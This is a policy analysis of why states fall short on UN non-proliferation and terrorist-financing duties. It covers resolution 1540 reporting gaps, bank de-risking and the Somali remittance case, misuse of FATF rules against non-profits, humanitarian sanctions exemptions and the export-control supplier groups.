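A binding Security Council decision applies equally to a state with hundreds of export licensing officers and a state with none. A government that falls short may be unable to comply, may put other work first, or may not want to comply. The right remedy depends on the reason, because training helps only a government that would use it, and a penalty won't help a country that can't afford to build a customs laboratory.

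### Inability, low priority and refusal

A government may fail to carry out a duty because it lacks capacity, has other priorities or is unwilling, but all three usually appear as the same blank entry in a UN table. Its behaviour elsewhere is better evidence of the reason. A government that lacks capacity will struggle with most technical work, including work it cares about, and should improve once it has trained people. A government with other priorities will do similar work quickly when something depends on it, as the Philippines did when it passed its first anti-money-laundering act a day before FATF's deadline. An unwilling government turns down help it could use, or does everything except the one duty that gets in its way.

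The eight states that have never reported under resolution 1540 probably have different reasons. Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* lists them as Somalia, North Korea, Gambia, Eswatini, Mauritania, Chad, Mali and Guinea. North Korea builds nuclear weapons and surely has officials who could answer the questions, so its silence looks like refusal. Somalia and Mali don't control all of their territory. But all eight had sent a first report on resolution 1373 by the end of 2003, when the United States was watching closely. Gambia and Eswatini therefore seem more likely to have given the 1540 report low priority than to have been unable to write it, though a ministry with few staff has to leave some work undone.

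States can reasonably put this work last. A West African health ministry, for example, has deadlier problems than a hypothetical biological weapon. José Javier De La Gasca of Ecuador, who chaired the 1540 Committee in 2024, suspected that many states saw the resolution as one more constraint on trade. He said so that year in *UNSCR 1540 Compass*, a journal from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI).

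### What the 2022 review measured

De La Gasca also gave the main figures from the latest comprehensive review of resolution 1540, which the committee finished in 2022 using data from 2019 and 2020. Each country's matrix had 228 fields, which makes 44,004 for all 193 members. The experts found a measure for 24,841 of them, or 56%. The share was 61% for nuclear, 58% for chemical and 50% for biological weapons, and it varied much more by region.

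| UN regional group | Share of fields with a measure | Average per country, out of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Other States | 86% | 196 |
| Eastern Europe | 85% | 194 |
| Asia-Pacific | 53% | 121 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 47% | 107 |
| Africa | 38% | 87 |

The Asia-Pacific and African groups had improved fastest since 2016, by about 10 and 8 percentage points respectively, while the world total had risen by about 6. At that pace, every field would be filled around 2050, though the last ones are probably the hardest to fill.

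States did best on duties that a parliament can meet by passing a law. The experts found 77% of the possible measures in place for prohibiting private actors from having these weapons, 51% for border and export controls, and only 40% for accounting for dangerous materials and guarding them. This suggests that lack of capacity is a large part of the problem, since guarding a laboratory, unlike passing a law, takes money every year.

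These percentages can overstate or understate how complete a country's controls are. As De La Gasca pointed out, a single relevant measure is enough to fill a field, so a field may be full even where the law is very incomplete. Every field also counts for every country, so a state with no nuclear material loses marks for having no rules on how to store it. Africa's 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the controls it needs are missing.

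Bilal Nsouli, who heads Lebanon's national commission on these weapons, told the same journal that his country had good laws in some areas but was weaker at technical work, such as training customs officers to recognise goods with both civilian and military uses. Several ministries shared responsibility for chemicals. Discussions of resolution 1540 could drag on for months and get lost between departments, until the prime minister set up the commission in late 2018 with members from 24 public bodies.

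In August 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. The chemical is a fertiliser and an explosive, not an ingredient of chemical weapons. It had been in a warehouse for nearly six years. Customs, port and court officials wrote to one another about it, but nobody took charge of moving it, so more money would not necessarily have helped.

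### The load on one poor country

Liberia has about 5.5 million people, and its government's 2025 budget was roughly $880 million, less than the $1.1 billion Standard Chartered paid for its money-laundering and sanctions failures. It also has the world's largest ship register by tonnage, which an American company runs from Virginia. So its controls matter more to other countries than its size suggests.

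| Who asks | What Liberia has to supply | When |
|---|---|---|
| CTED, for resolution 1373 | Information for a survey of its counter-terrorism laws and practice; access, if it agrees to a visit | When CTED updates its assessment |
| 1540 Committee | Information on laws and controls for the matrix | Before each comprehensive review, and when the law changes |
| GIABA, the FATF-style body for West Africa | Laws, statistics and cases for 51 ratings, and interviews during a visit | Every several years, with follow-up reports in between |
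| Chemical and biological weapons treaties | Declarations about relevant chemicals and laboratories | Every year |

The Council provided no money for any of these duties. Suppose a Liberian official needs half a day per field to find the relevant law, check that it is still in force and write it up for the 1540 matrix. The 228 fields would take 114 working days, or more than five months. The UN's experts fill in the matrix, but they rely mostly on what governments send them. According to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, Liberia last sent a national report in 2013. In April 2026, a UN coordinator visiting Monrovia for a workshop on the biological weapons treaty raised the matter and gave officials templates for a new report.

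Much of the reporting overlaps. CTED, the 1540 experts and GIABA's assessors all ask for answers about the financing of forbidden activities and about goods or cash crossing borders, but each requires them in a different format. A shared questionnaire might save Liberia more time than another workshop would.

UN contact lists suggest how few people do this work in small states. Haiti's contact for resolution 1540 is a diplomat in New York who also follows the Security Council and one of the General Assembly's main committees. The Marshall Islands lists the head of its foreign ministry and five colleagues, all from the ministry or its missions abroad and none from customs or the police. According to the Stimson Center, a 2020 survey reached the contacts of 105 countries and got 34 replies, and many respondents found reporting difficult and were unclear about their role. Britain, by contrast,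 plans to have several departments revise its whole matrix together for the 2027 review.

### How assistance is meant to work

Resolution 1540 requires every state to comply but only "invites" states with the means to help the others. In the procedure that UNICRI (2024) describes, a government fills in a form saying what help it wants, such as legal drafting, detection equipment or training, and which paragraph of the resolution the request relates to. It sends the form to the chair of the resolution's committee through its mission in New York, or includes the request in a national report or action plan. The committee publishes the request and tries to match it with a country or organisation that has offered that kind of help, which then decides whether to respond. A government can also ask the committee directly for help with drafting a report, a plan or the request.

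Few governments use the system. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) counted 33 requests for a match from 24 states as of June that year. Another 11 states had asked for direct help with a report or a plan. By October 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help, but only five requests had come in over the previous year (1540 Committee, 2025).

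The low number of requests may not reflect a lack of demand, since some of the offers may be out of date. In 2024 the committee asked every member state and 39 organisations to update theirs, and by August 2025 two states and one organisation had done so. Governments can also go straight to a donor. In February 2026 India trained more than 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia and Namibia, in a programme it runs with UNODA. And a ministry with nobody free to write a report may have nobody free to write a request. A government that doesn't care about the resolution won't ask either, so it's impossible to tell from the low numbers whether states lack the means to act or give the resolution low priority.

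The chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, did not say in his August and October 2025 briefings how many requests had been met. He reported that the procedure was revised in November 2024 to speed up replies and delivery. A count of the requests that led to a new law or a trained unit would be much more useful than the count of offers, and would help show which governments had failed to comply only because they lacked the means.

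UN budget cuts have slowed the work. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who handles the committee's business, told UNODA that the 2026 programme of work had to allow extra time for translation because of staff reductions. Money from donors is tighter too, and in March 2026 UN bodies and regional coordinators met to discuss sharing costs. UNODA has proposed a training project for small island states and an AI tool to help officials identify controlled goods, but in June it was still looking for partners and funding for both. No one yet has a good measure of how much help countries have lost.

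Some of the delay is political, and more money would not have fixed it. The committee's experts can act on a proposal only if no member objects. Russia wants to keep them under strict direction, while the United States wants less oversight, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). In November 2025 the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. That year the committee went through six drafts of its annual programme without agreeing on any.

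### Is a rule only as strong as its weakest applier?

The committee's first chair, Mihnea Motoc of Romania, made a version of this argument when 67 states had still not reported. UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted* quotes his warning that smugglers might use the territory of states that did not fully meet their obligations.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer formalised the idea in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. Floodwater comes in over the lowest part, so the smallest contribution determines how well the whole island is protected. He contrasted this with cases in which the best contribution protects everyone, such as a missile defence in which one hit is enough.

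Good controls in the exporting country can make up for a weak port. Suppose a country catches nine in ten illegal exports of a machine for making weapons, and the rest pass through a port that catches none. One in ten gets through. If the port starts to catch half, one in twenty gets through. If the port still catches none and the exporting country catches only half, five in ten get through. But strict controls in one country no longer matter if smugglers can buy the same machine in a country with none.

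Abdul Qadeer Khan's network did roughly that when it had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, but Western governments stopped the shipment to Libya, so a few capable states made up for a gap elsewhere. Private firms can also make up for such gaps. The courier company DHL told the UN's experts that it screens shipments, customers and suppliers under central rules. It operates in more than 220 countries and territories, including many with weak export controls, although smugglers can choose another carrier.

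How much a country's poor laws matter also depends on the weapon. Only about two dozen countries have more than a kilogram of material that could be used directly in a nuclear bomb, and poor laws in a country with none make little difference to how well the others guard theirs. Dangerous germs are much more widespread, in nature and in ordinary hospital laboratories, so poor laws in any one country matter more. The 2022 review also found the fewest measures for biological weapons.

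### Uniform duties or duties scaled to risk

One argument for giving every state the same duties is that risk can move quickly from one country to another. Few people would have called Malaysia a nuclear supplier before 2003. Smugglers would use a list of exempt countries to decide where to go, and governments would fight over who belonged on it. Identical duties also spare the Council from ranking its own members.

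The UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), already scales some duties to risk. Under a small quantities protocol, it suspends most of its checks on a state with little or no nuclear material. The Security Council accepted this kind of scaling in resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which called on states to bring full safeguards or a modified version of the protocol into force. The arrangement spares dozens of small countries pointless work, but somebody has to notice when a country's risk changes. Saudi Arabia kept the older, laxer version for years while it was building its first research reactor, and asked to give it up only in 2024.

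The case for scaling duties to a state's means is that officials' time is limited. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argued in *Looking Like a State* (2013) that poor countries often copy the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, because donors reward the form. They added that asking a weak administration to do too much too soon can damage the capacity it has. The evidence on money laundering fits the claim about copying well, since many more countries have laws on company ownership than get results from them. Some rich countries also have these laws but don't get results, so a lack of means can't explain the whole gap.

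Model laws are still useful. The Stimson Center found that sharing them had helped governments agree on what "appropriate" and "effective" mean in resolution 1540, and it arranged for lawyers and law students to draft prototype legislation without charge, mainly for the Caribbean. In 2025, 14 years after the Council asked it to consider a technical reference guide, the 1540 Committee approved one on export controls. These texts save a small ministry months of drafting, but the state still needs people to issue licences and inspect shipments.

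The word "appropriate" already gives governments some room to scale their controls. Nsouli sensibly uses it to put chemicals first, since Lebanon has no nuclear facilities. But the matrix has the same 228 fields for Lebanon as for France, and the committee's experts may not tell a government which ones to leave until later. FATF has gone further by concentrating on larger financial systems and giving the poorest countries more time.

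It would probably be best to give every state the same prohibitions but vary the controls by country. Every state can make it a crime to help someone build a nerve agent, and without such a law its courts might have to release someone who did. Accounting systems, licensing offices and guards cost far more than a law, and a country needs them mainly when it has something to guard or ship. Under this arrangement, Liberia would have few duties on nuclear storage and heavy ones on its ship register, where a failure would do the most harm to other countries.

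## Harms to banking access and civil society

Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing have harmed many people who never broke them. Banks have closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and charities, and some governments have used FATF's standard on non-profit organisations to control their critics. FATF reviewed these harms in 2021, and both it and the Security Council have made corrections.

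### Why a bank drops an honest customer

De-risking means a bank drops a whole group of customers, or a whole country, instead of managing each customer's risk. This can make sense for the bank even if nearly all of those customers are honest.

Suppose a firm that sends migrants' money home pays its bank $60,000 a year in fees. The bank spends $35,000 a year checking the firm's transfers, so it earns $25,000. But its managers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a transfer will reach a terrorist group and bring a $50 million fine. This adds an expected cost of $50,000 a year, so the bank expects to lose $25,000 a year on the account. A small relief charity might pay $4,000 a year in fees and need $6,000 of checks, so the bank would lose $2,000 even with no risk of a fine.

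Cheaper checks would help the charity more than the transfer firm. If checks cost half as much, the charity's account would cover the cost of its own, but the bank would still lose $7,500 on the transfer firm. The firm needs its bank to worry less about being fined. If the regulator made clear that it would not fine a bank for an honest mistake, and the managers then put the chance of a fine at 1 in 10,000, the firm's account would earn the bank $20,000 even with the full checks.

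The bank could also vet each transfer firm and keep only the safest as customers, but vetting costs money too, so it may close all their accounts. In making that decision, the bank doesn't count the harm to families who were waiting for the money.

### Fewer links between banks

Most cross-border payments go through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them. A bank in Samoa, for example, needs a correspondent to pay a supplier in US dollars. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The Bank for International Settlements (2021) put the fall at about 25% by 2020.

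The figures for individual regions run to 2022. These are from CPMI (2023), a data release by the payments committee that the BIS hosts:

| Region | Fall in links to banks abroad, 2011–22 | Links left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | 62.6% | 564 |
| Polynesia | 54.0% | 292 |
| Caribbean | 52.1% | 1,596 |
| Eastern Africa | 38.1% | 2,763 |
| Northern Europe | 35.8% | 18,427 |
| Western Africa | 22.5% | 2,216 |
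| Northern America | 19.4% | 8,709 |

Northern Europe lost nearly as large a share of its correspondent banking links as Eastern Africa, and Western Africa lost much less than either, although FATF listed several West African countries in those years. Ordinary cost-cutting after the 2008 financial crisis therefore probably caused a good part of the fall. But Northern Europe could lose a third of its links and still have plenty, while small island states had few to begin with. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* calls the number left in the Pacific unsustainably low.

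Few countries have lost access completely. More often, payments pass through a longer chain of banks, each of which makes its own checks and adds to the cost. Sending $200 abroad cost 6.5% on average in early 2025 (Smets 2025, *Cross-border payments*). Costs are higher in countries with fewer correspondent banks.

Charities that work abroad have trouble too. In a British survey by the Charity Finance Group, 79% of charities reported difficulty getting or using ordinary banking services. Charities cited this survey, among others, to FATF in the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Global NPO Coalition input for UC workstream on derisking and financial exclusion*. Charities with problems are more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), by Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall, used a random sample and still found that two-thirds of American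 non-profits working abroad had banking problems. Most of these were delays, higher fees and requests for more documents. Only about 6% had lost an account, but 42% said they sometimes carried cash.

### Somalia's money-transfer firms

In 2013 Somalia had hardly any banks that could deal with foreign ones. Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year through money-transfer firms, compared with at most $800 million in humanitarian aid, according to the Rift Valley Institute's *Remittance transfers to Somalia*. At least 40% of the population depended on this money, according to The Independent's *Why Barclays wants to cut Somalia's 'money transfer' lifeline*. The transfer firms relied on accounts at large foreign banks.

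On 8 May 2013, Barclays wrote to Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer firm, to say it would close the firm's account. Barclays was the last global bank to offer accounts to Somali money transfer firms. The Council on Foreign Relations (2014) counted almost 250 transfer firms that received the same notice. The Rift Valley Institute found no documented breach of financial rules behind the closures and attributed them to banks' general aversion to risk. ODI, a London research institute, found that banks gave no detailed explanation in most such cases.

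Dahabshiil sued, and on 5 November the High Court in London ordered Barclays to keep serving the firm. The Atlantic Council's *Barclays and the Somali Remittances Crisis* described the ruling as narrow and unlikely to last. The two companies settled in April 2014, and the account stayed open until that autumn.

The collapse that aid agencies had feared did not happen. The World Bank estimated that Somalia received $1.4 billion in remittances in 2015. Transfer firms found smaller banks, and some flew cash to Dubai. Cash is much harder for police to trace than a bank transfer, so here de-risking worked against the purpose of the rules.

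### FATF's standards or national fines?

FATF had never listed Somalia, so a listing can't explain why Barclays pulled out. The bank had more direct reasons to be nervous. In 2010 it had paid $298 million to American authorities for breaking US sanctions. In December 2012, five months before the letter to Dahabshiil, HSBC had agreed to pay $1.9 billion in the United States over drug money and sanctions violations. FATF can't fine anyone itself. It asks countries to have penalties that deter violations, but each country decides how large they are, and the American ones have been by far the largest.

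FATF listing does matter for other countries. Rice and von Peter compared countries' losses of correspondent banks between 2012 and 2018, allowing for growth, trade and similar factors. Losses were about 20 percentage points larger in countries that FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk than in others, while a short time on its list of monitored countries had little or no effect. Years under US sanctions did not have the effect they expected, and some long-sanctioned countries even gained correspondent banks.

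This result doesn't rule out the United States as a cause, although it seems to point to FATF. A comparison between countries can't detect a fear of fines that affects all of them. A bank that has just paid a huge fine may cut links everywhere, and the regression would count those cuts as part of the general decline.

FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) concluded that concerns about profit, not rules against money laundering, were the main cause of de-risking. A survey that Rice and von Peter cite seems to support this, since only about 22% of banks said they had ended relationships because of compliance or reputation. But about a third said they had left relationships that were no longer profitable partly because of the checks they had to make. The bank in the example above could truthfully say that it dropped the transfer firm because the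 account lost money, even though it did so only because of the feared fine. FATF accepts that compliance costs can reduce profits, so the two explanations overlap.

Pavlidis argues in *The dark side of anti-money laundering* that FATF's standards are not the only cause of de-risking but can prolong and worsen it. That seems about right. The standards make checks more expensive everywhere, and repeated listing does extra damage, but fines by a few national regulators better explain why banks won't accept even a small risk.

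### Recommendation 8 on non-profit organisations

In one of its special recommendations of October 2001, FATF called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to abuse and told countries to make sure terrorists could not misuse them. Some charities had funded al-Qaida, but FATF had not shown that charities in general were riskier than, say, trading companies. Its wording covered a village choir as well as a relief agency in a war zone. The rule became Recommendation 8 in 2012.

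Early reviewers seem to have rewarded strict control of charities. Ben Hayes, in *Counter-terrorism, 'Policy Laundering' and the FATF* (2012), found that reviewers had rated only five countries fully compliant with the rule on charities. Two were Egypt and Tunisia, then under the authoritarian governments that protesters overthrew in 2011.

In June 2016 FATF dropped the claim that non-profits were particularly vulnerable and limited the rule to organisations that a country had identified as at risk. Many governments went on regulating all non-profits. In its 2021 stocktake, FATF found that most countries had not properly assessed the risks in their non-profit sector.

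FATF revised Recommendation 8 for the second time in October 2023. Countries must now identify which organisations fit FATF's definition, which covers bodies that mainly raise or pay out money for charitable, religious, educational and similar purposes. They must then assess the risks and apply measures that are "focused, proportionate and risk-based", according to the draft text in FATF's *Amendments to the text of Recommendation 8 and its Interpretive Note*. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *FATF Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and Best Practices Paper* quotes a statement in which FATF admitted that misapplication of its rules had had a "chilling effect" on charitable work. RUSI's *Good Intentions*, a 2021 commentary from the British defence institute, had predicted that the stocktake would point to reforms FATF would be unwilling to make, which proved too pessimistic at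 least for the text of Recommendation 8.

Some charities and lawyers still ask why non-profits need their own recommendation when the general ban on funding terrorists already covers them. How reviewers apply the rule may matter more than its text. FATF found that past evaluations had not consistently considered whether a country's measures disrupted legitimate charities, so a government could expect criticism for too few controls but not necessarily for too many. Most evaluations also left out possible human rights abuses linked to the standards, even when credible sources had widely reported them.

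### Restrictive laws in FATF's name

The stocktake acknowledged that countries had justified restrictions on non-profits as "FATF compliance", in some cases intentionally misapplying the standards. It did not name the countries, but some examples are well documented.

Zimbabwe was on the grey list in November 2021 when its government published a bill to amend the law on private voluntary organisations. The bill's memorandum listed compliance with FATF's recommendations as a main aim. The bill would have let the government suspend an organisation's leaders and appoint trustees in their place, and would have made it an offence for an organisation to support or oppose a political party. FATF took Zimbabwe off the list in March 2022. The government kept pursuing the law without the pressure of the listing, and the president signed a version of it in April 2025.

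Nicaragua's government also cited FATF when it passed a law in 2022 that gave the interior ministry wide powers over non-profits. By August 2024 the government had closed more than 5,000 of them, including universities, church groups and medical associations. In June 2022 FATF said it was concerned that misuse of its standards was suppressing Nicaragua's non-profit sector. Four months later it still took Nicaragua off the grey list, while advising the country to make its supervision risk-based.

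In Turkey the link to FATF is more genuine. FATF's 2019 evaluation found serious gaps in how the country froze assets linked to weapons of mass destruction, and a December 2020 law addressed them. But most of that law covered other subjects. It let the interior minister suspend an association's officials if prosecutors charged them with terrorism offences, a serious power in a country that prosecutes many journalists and activists on such charges. When FATF grey-listed Turkey in October 2021, it urged the government not to disrupt legitimate activity such as fundraising.

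For Zimbabwe and Nicaragua, FATF's standard was mainly a pretext for these restrictions. Zimbabwe went further than the standard required and kept pursuing restrictions after FATF took it off the list. Nicaragua's government had begun to close organisations that criticised it in 2018, more than a year before FATF listed the country. In Turkey, FATF's review was a real reason for part of the law and an excuse for the rest.

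Even when the FATF standard is only a pretext, it can do harm by letting a government present a crackdown as an international duty, which makes it harder for foreign diplomats and local judges to object. The lack of an agreed definition of terrorism also helps such governments. Other governments have no wish to silence anyone but regulate every charity because they fear a bad rating, and for them the standard probably is a cause. FATF has never estimated how many cases are of each kind.

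The UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, has followed the problem for years. In 2015 Ben Emmerson, who then held the post, reported to the General Assembly on civil society. He treated rules on terrorist financing as a source of restrictions separate from broad counter-terrorism laws and bans on material support.

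His successor, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, found that at least 140 governments adopted counter-terrorism laws between 2001 and 2018, and that some defended them simply as compliance with international requirements. According to a UN summary of her work, 66% of the complaints that holders of the post sent to governments from 2005 to 2018 were about measures against civil society or human rights defenders. These figures show that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure how often the laws are misused, because the rapporteur hears mainly from people with a grievance. They also cover all counter-terrorism law, and FATF's standards are only one part of it.

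### Exemptions and revisions

In resolution 2462 of 2019, better known for endorsing FATF, the Security Council urged but did not require states to consider how measures against terrorist financing might affect purely humanitarian work. It did demand that these measures comply with international law, including human rights law, but states already had to ensure that.

Resolution 2664 of 9 December 2022 is much stronger. It lets aid groups provide money, goods and services needed for humanitarian assistance or basic human needs without violating UN asset freezes. The exemption covers UN agencies, many of the non-governmental groups that work with them, and their staff and contractors. India abstained, and the other fourteen Council members voted in favour. The United States and Ireland prepared the text, according to CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*. For the sanctions on the Islamic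 State group and al-Qaida, the exemption was limited to two years because some states feared that people on the sanctions list would get hold of the aid. Resolution 2761 removed that limit in December 2024.

In Yemen and north-west Syria, an aid group can't avoid paying utility charges or its staff's income tax to bodies on the sanctions lists. IPI Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) explains that a UN Security Council exemption now lets groups make these payments without fear of violating UN sanctions. But the exemption is for asset freezes, and the Council also requires states to punish the financing of terrorism. *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024) finds it uncertain whether the exemption applies to that duty. The same tax payment could therefore be lawful under UN sanctions but a crime under a national law on terrorist financing.

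FATF added the exemption to its own standard on terrorism sanctions in June 2026. The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus* reports that countries will have to comply with it, so FATF's reviews should help enforce the exemption as well as the asset freezes.

FATF had already changed its rules on ordinary banking. About 1.4 billion people had no bank account (FATF, 2025), and the stocktake had found that FATF's own text was part of the reason. The text required extra checks for high risks but left simpler checks for low risks optional. FATF revised it in February 2025 to say that countries should allow and encourage the simpler checks. It also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defined (Comsure, *FATF's 2025 implementation of revisions to the FATF Standards*, 2025). A bank might now let a migrant open an account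 for small transfers with fewer documents.

### Whether the corrections work

Early reports on resolution 2664 are good. In November 2024 the current Special Rapporteur, Ben Saul, said that aid groups found it easier to make payments, donors were more willing to give, and de-risking had become less common, according to Scoop's *Special Rapporteur Urges Security Council To Renew Humanitarian Exemption To Counter-Terrorism Sanctions* (2024). He saw no evidence that more aid was being diverted, and the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) also found no reported abuse, which answers the main objection to the exemption.

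The evidence on banks is more limited. The IPI Global Observatory mentioned one organisation whose banks investigated its payments less often after the resolution, but warned that such changes are hard to attribute to the exemption alone. Saul and the International Peace Institute were also arguing for renewal at the time. A count of delayed and refused payments before and after December 2022 would be stronger evidence.

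It is too early to judge FATF's 2025 changes, and their effects may remain hard to measure. The BIS committee's annual figures on correspondent banks end with 2022, so they can't show whether links recovered afterwards. Simpler checks should help customers like the small charity in the example, but they do little about banks' fear of fines. In October 2026, a conference of regulators, banks and campaign groups still found that legal uncertainty leads to de-risking, according to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026).

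In June 2025 FATF also adopted a procedure for dealing with governments that misapply its standards to non-profits. It applies while a country is in follow-up or on the grey list, so FATF can raise the matter when the government most wants its approval. But neither charities nor the UN's Special Rapporteurs can start the procedure (Global NPO Coalition on FATF, 2025). If Nicaragua closed a charity today, the charity would have to persuade a FATF member to complain, and then find a second backer among other governments in the network, the IMF or the World Bank.

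## Export-control and interdiction groups that stayed outside the United Nations

Four groups of exporting countries each agree on which sensitive goods should require an export licence. Unlike FATF and the Kimberley Process, they have never obtained a UN resolution urging every state to follow their rules. Many non-members use their lists anyway, and the Security Council has made some of the lists binding for trade with North Korea and Iran. A fifth group, the Proliferation Security Initiative, helps governments stop suspect cargo in transit.

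### What the four groups control

| Group | What it controls | First year | Members | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment, and other goods useful for making a bomb | 1975 | 48 | Both |
| Australia Group | Chemicals, germs and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons | 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | Neither |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | 1987 | 35 | Russia only |
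| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms, and goods with both civilian and military uses | 1996 | 42 | Russia only |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group were responses to the misuse of civilian exports. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and seven supplier governments started meeting in London the next year. The Australia Group formed after Iraq made chemical weapons, partly from ingredients bought from Western firms, and used them against Iran. The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime.

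Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western countries had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia was one of Wassenaar's founders. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members must run export controls as strict as those of the former CoCom countries and follow the main weapons treaties.

None of the four groups has a founding treaty. Members agree on lists and guidelines by consensus, and each government puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Listed goods can still be exported with a licence. Suppose a German firm wants to sell a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel to a pesticide factory abroad. German officials check the buyer, and if they refuse the licence, they notify the rest of the Australia Group. The other members have promised to consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale, so the buyer can't simply order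 the vessel from a Swiss competitor. The buyer can still try a supplier in a country outside the group.

### Why the members stayed outside

The groups publish their control lists but keep the discussions behind them confidential. An explanation of why a pump becomes dangerous above a certain size would help a weapons designer, and a notice of a refused sale may reveal that an intelligence service is watching a particular front company. In a universal body, the government behind that company would also receive the notice.

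A small group can also change its lists faster. The Australia Group normally revises its lists every year. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its lists of chemicals until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect and a year after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury.

Members also feared that negotiating in the United Nations would weaken their rules. The United Nations has many more buyers of advanced technology than sellers, so an open negotiation would probably have produced shorter control lists, or demands for technology in return for longer ones. For a long time, the suppliers also did not much need other countries to agree. The seven governments that met in London in 1975 controlled most of the world's nuclear exports, so they could make a rule effective by applying it themselves. This reason for staying outside the United Nations weakens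 as more countries learn to make the goods.

### Stopping cargo at sea

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków in May 2003, with ten other governments. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. A government joins by endorsing a short statement of principles. In doing so, it promises to share information about suspect shipments, search ships in its own ports and seriously consider letting others board ships that fly its flag. More than a hundred states have endorsed the statement, but China has not.

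The principles give nobody new legal powers. On the high seas, a foreign navy normally needs the consent of the state where a ship is registered to board it. The United States therefore signed separate agreements with the countries with the largest ship registers, starting with Liberia in February 2004. If American officials suspect that a Liberian ship is carrying missile parts, they ask Liberia for permission to board it, and if they hear nothing within two hours, they may assume consent. A few such agreements, including one with Panama, cover a large share of the world's merchant ships, which makes them an easy way to extend a rule without asking 193 governments to agree to it.

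These agreements would not have let the United States keep the missiles on the *So San*, because Yemen had bought them legally. The Council had left interdiction out of resolution 1540, but it went further against North Korea in resolution 2397 of December 2017, which requires states to seize a ship in their ports if they have reasonable grounds to believe it has broken the sanctions. On the high seas, the Council still asked for the consent of the state where the ship was registered.

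Members keep most operations secret, so the initiative's achievements are hard to judge. American officials credited it with the seizure of centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*, while others described the seizure as a separate operation.

### The case against the clubs

Many developing countries regard the groups as cartels that deny them technology. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all promise their parties wide access to equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and these countries feel that the suppliers have taken back part of that promise in meetings that excluded them. The complaint became harder to dismiss in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, let its members sell nuclear goods to India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty could reasonably ask what they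 had gained from following the rules.

China has taken this grievance to the General Assembly four times since 2021, in a resolution on peaceful uses of technology. The resolution received 78 votes in favour in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). In 2024, 53 states voted against it and 24 abstained (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2024).

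The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) quote a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said the vote was again high but gave no figure. He named AI among the technologies widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned the building of a technological "iron curtain".

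The resolution creates no legal duties. In the 2024 version, the Assembly "urges" states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations, and "encourages" talks that might lead to guiding principles. In the most contested paragraph, it "notes with concern" that restrictions on exports are increasing, and that some states are trying to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements". The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on that paragraph separately, with 87 states in favour, 53 against and 22 abstaining. The whole draft then received 102 votes in favour.

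China weakened a demand in the resolution to win those votes. In 2022 the resolution called for the groups to be open to participation by all states. By 2024 it called only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which a group can satisfy by holding briefings. SIPRI considered this demand less radical, although the criticism of export restrictions had become harsher.

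Members of the groups did not vote as a bloc. Russia, South Africa and Kazakhstan have supported all three earlier resolutions. Brazil moved from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024, as it was finishing terms as chair of both the nuclear and the missile group. Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. India, which by then belonged to every group except the nuclear one, voted against the contested paragraph and abstained on the whole text. Some changes probably had little to do with export controls. Nauru opposed the 2022 resolution, then switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China, and later sponsored the 2024 resolution.

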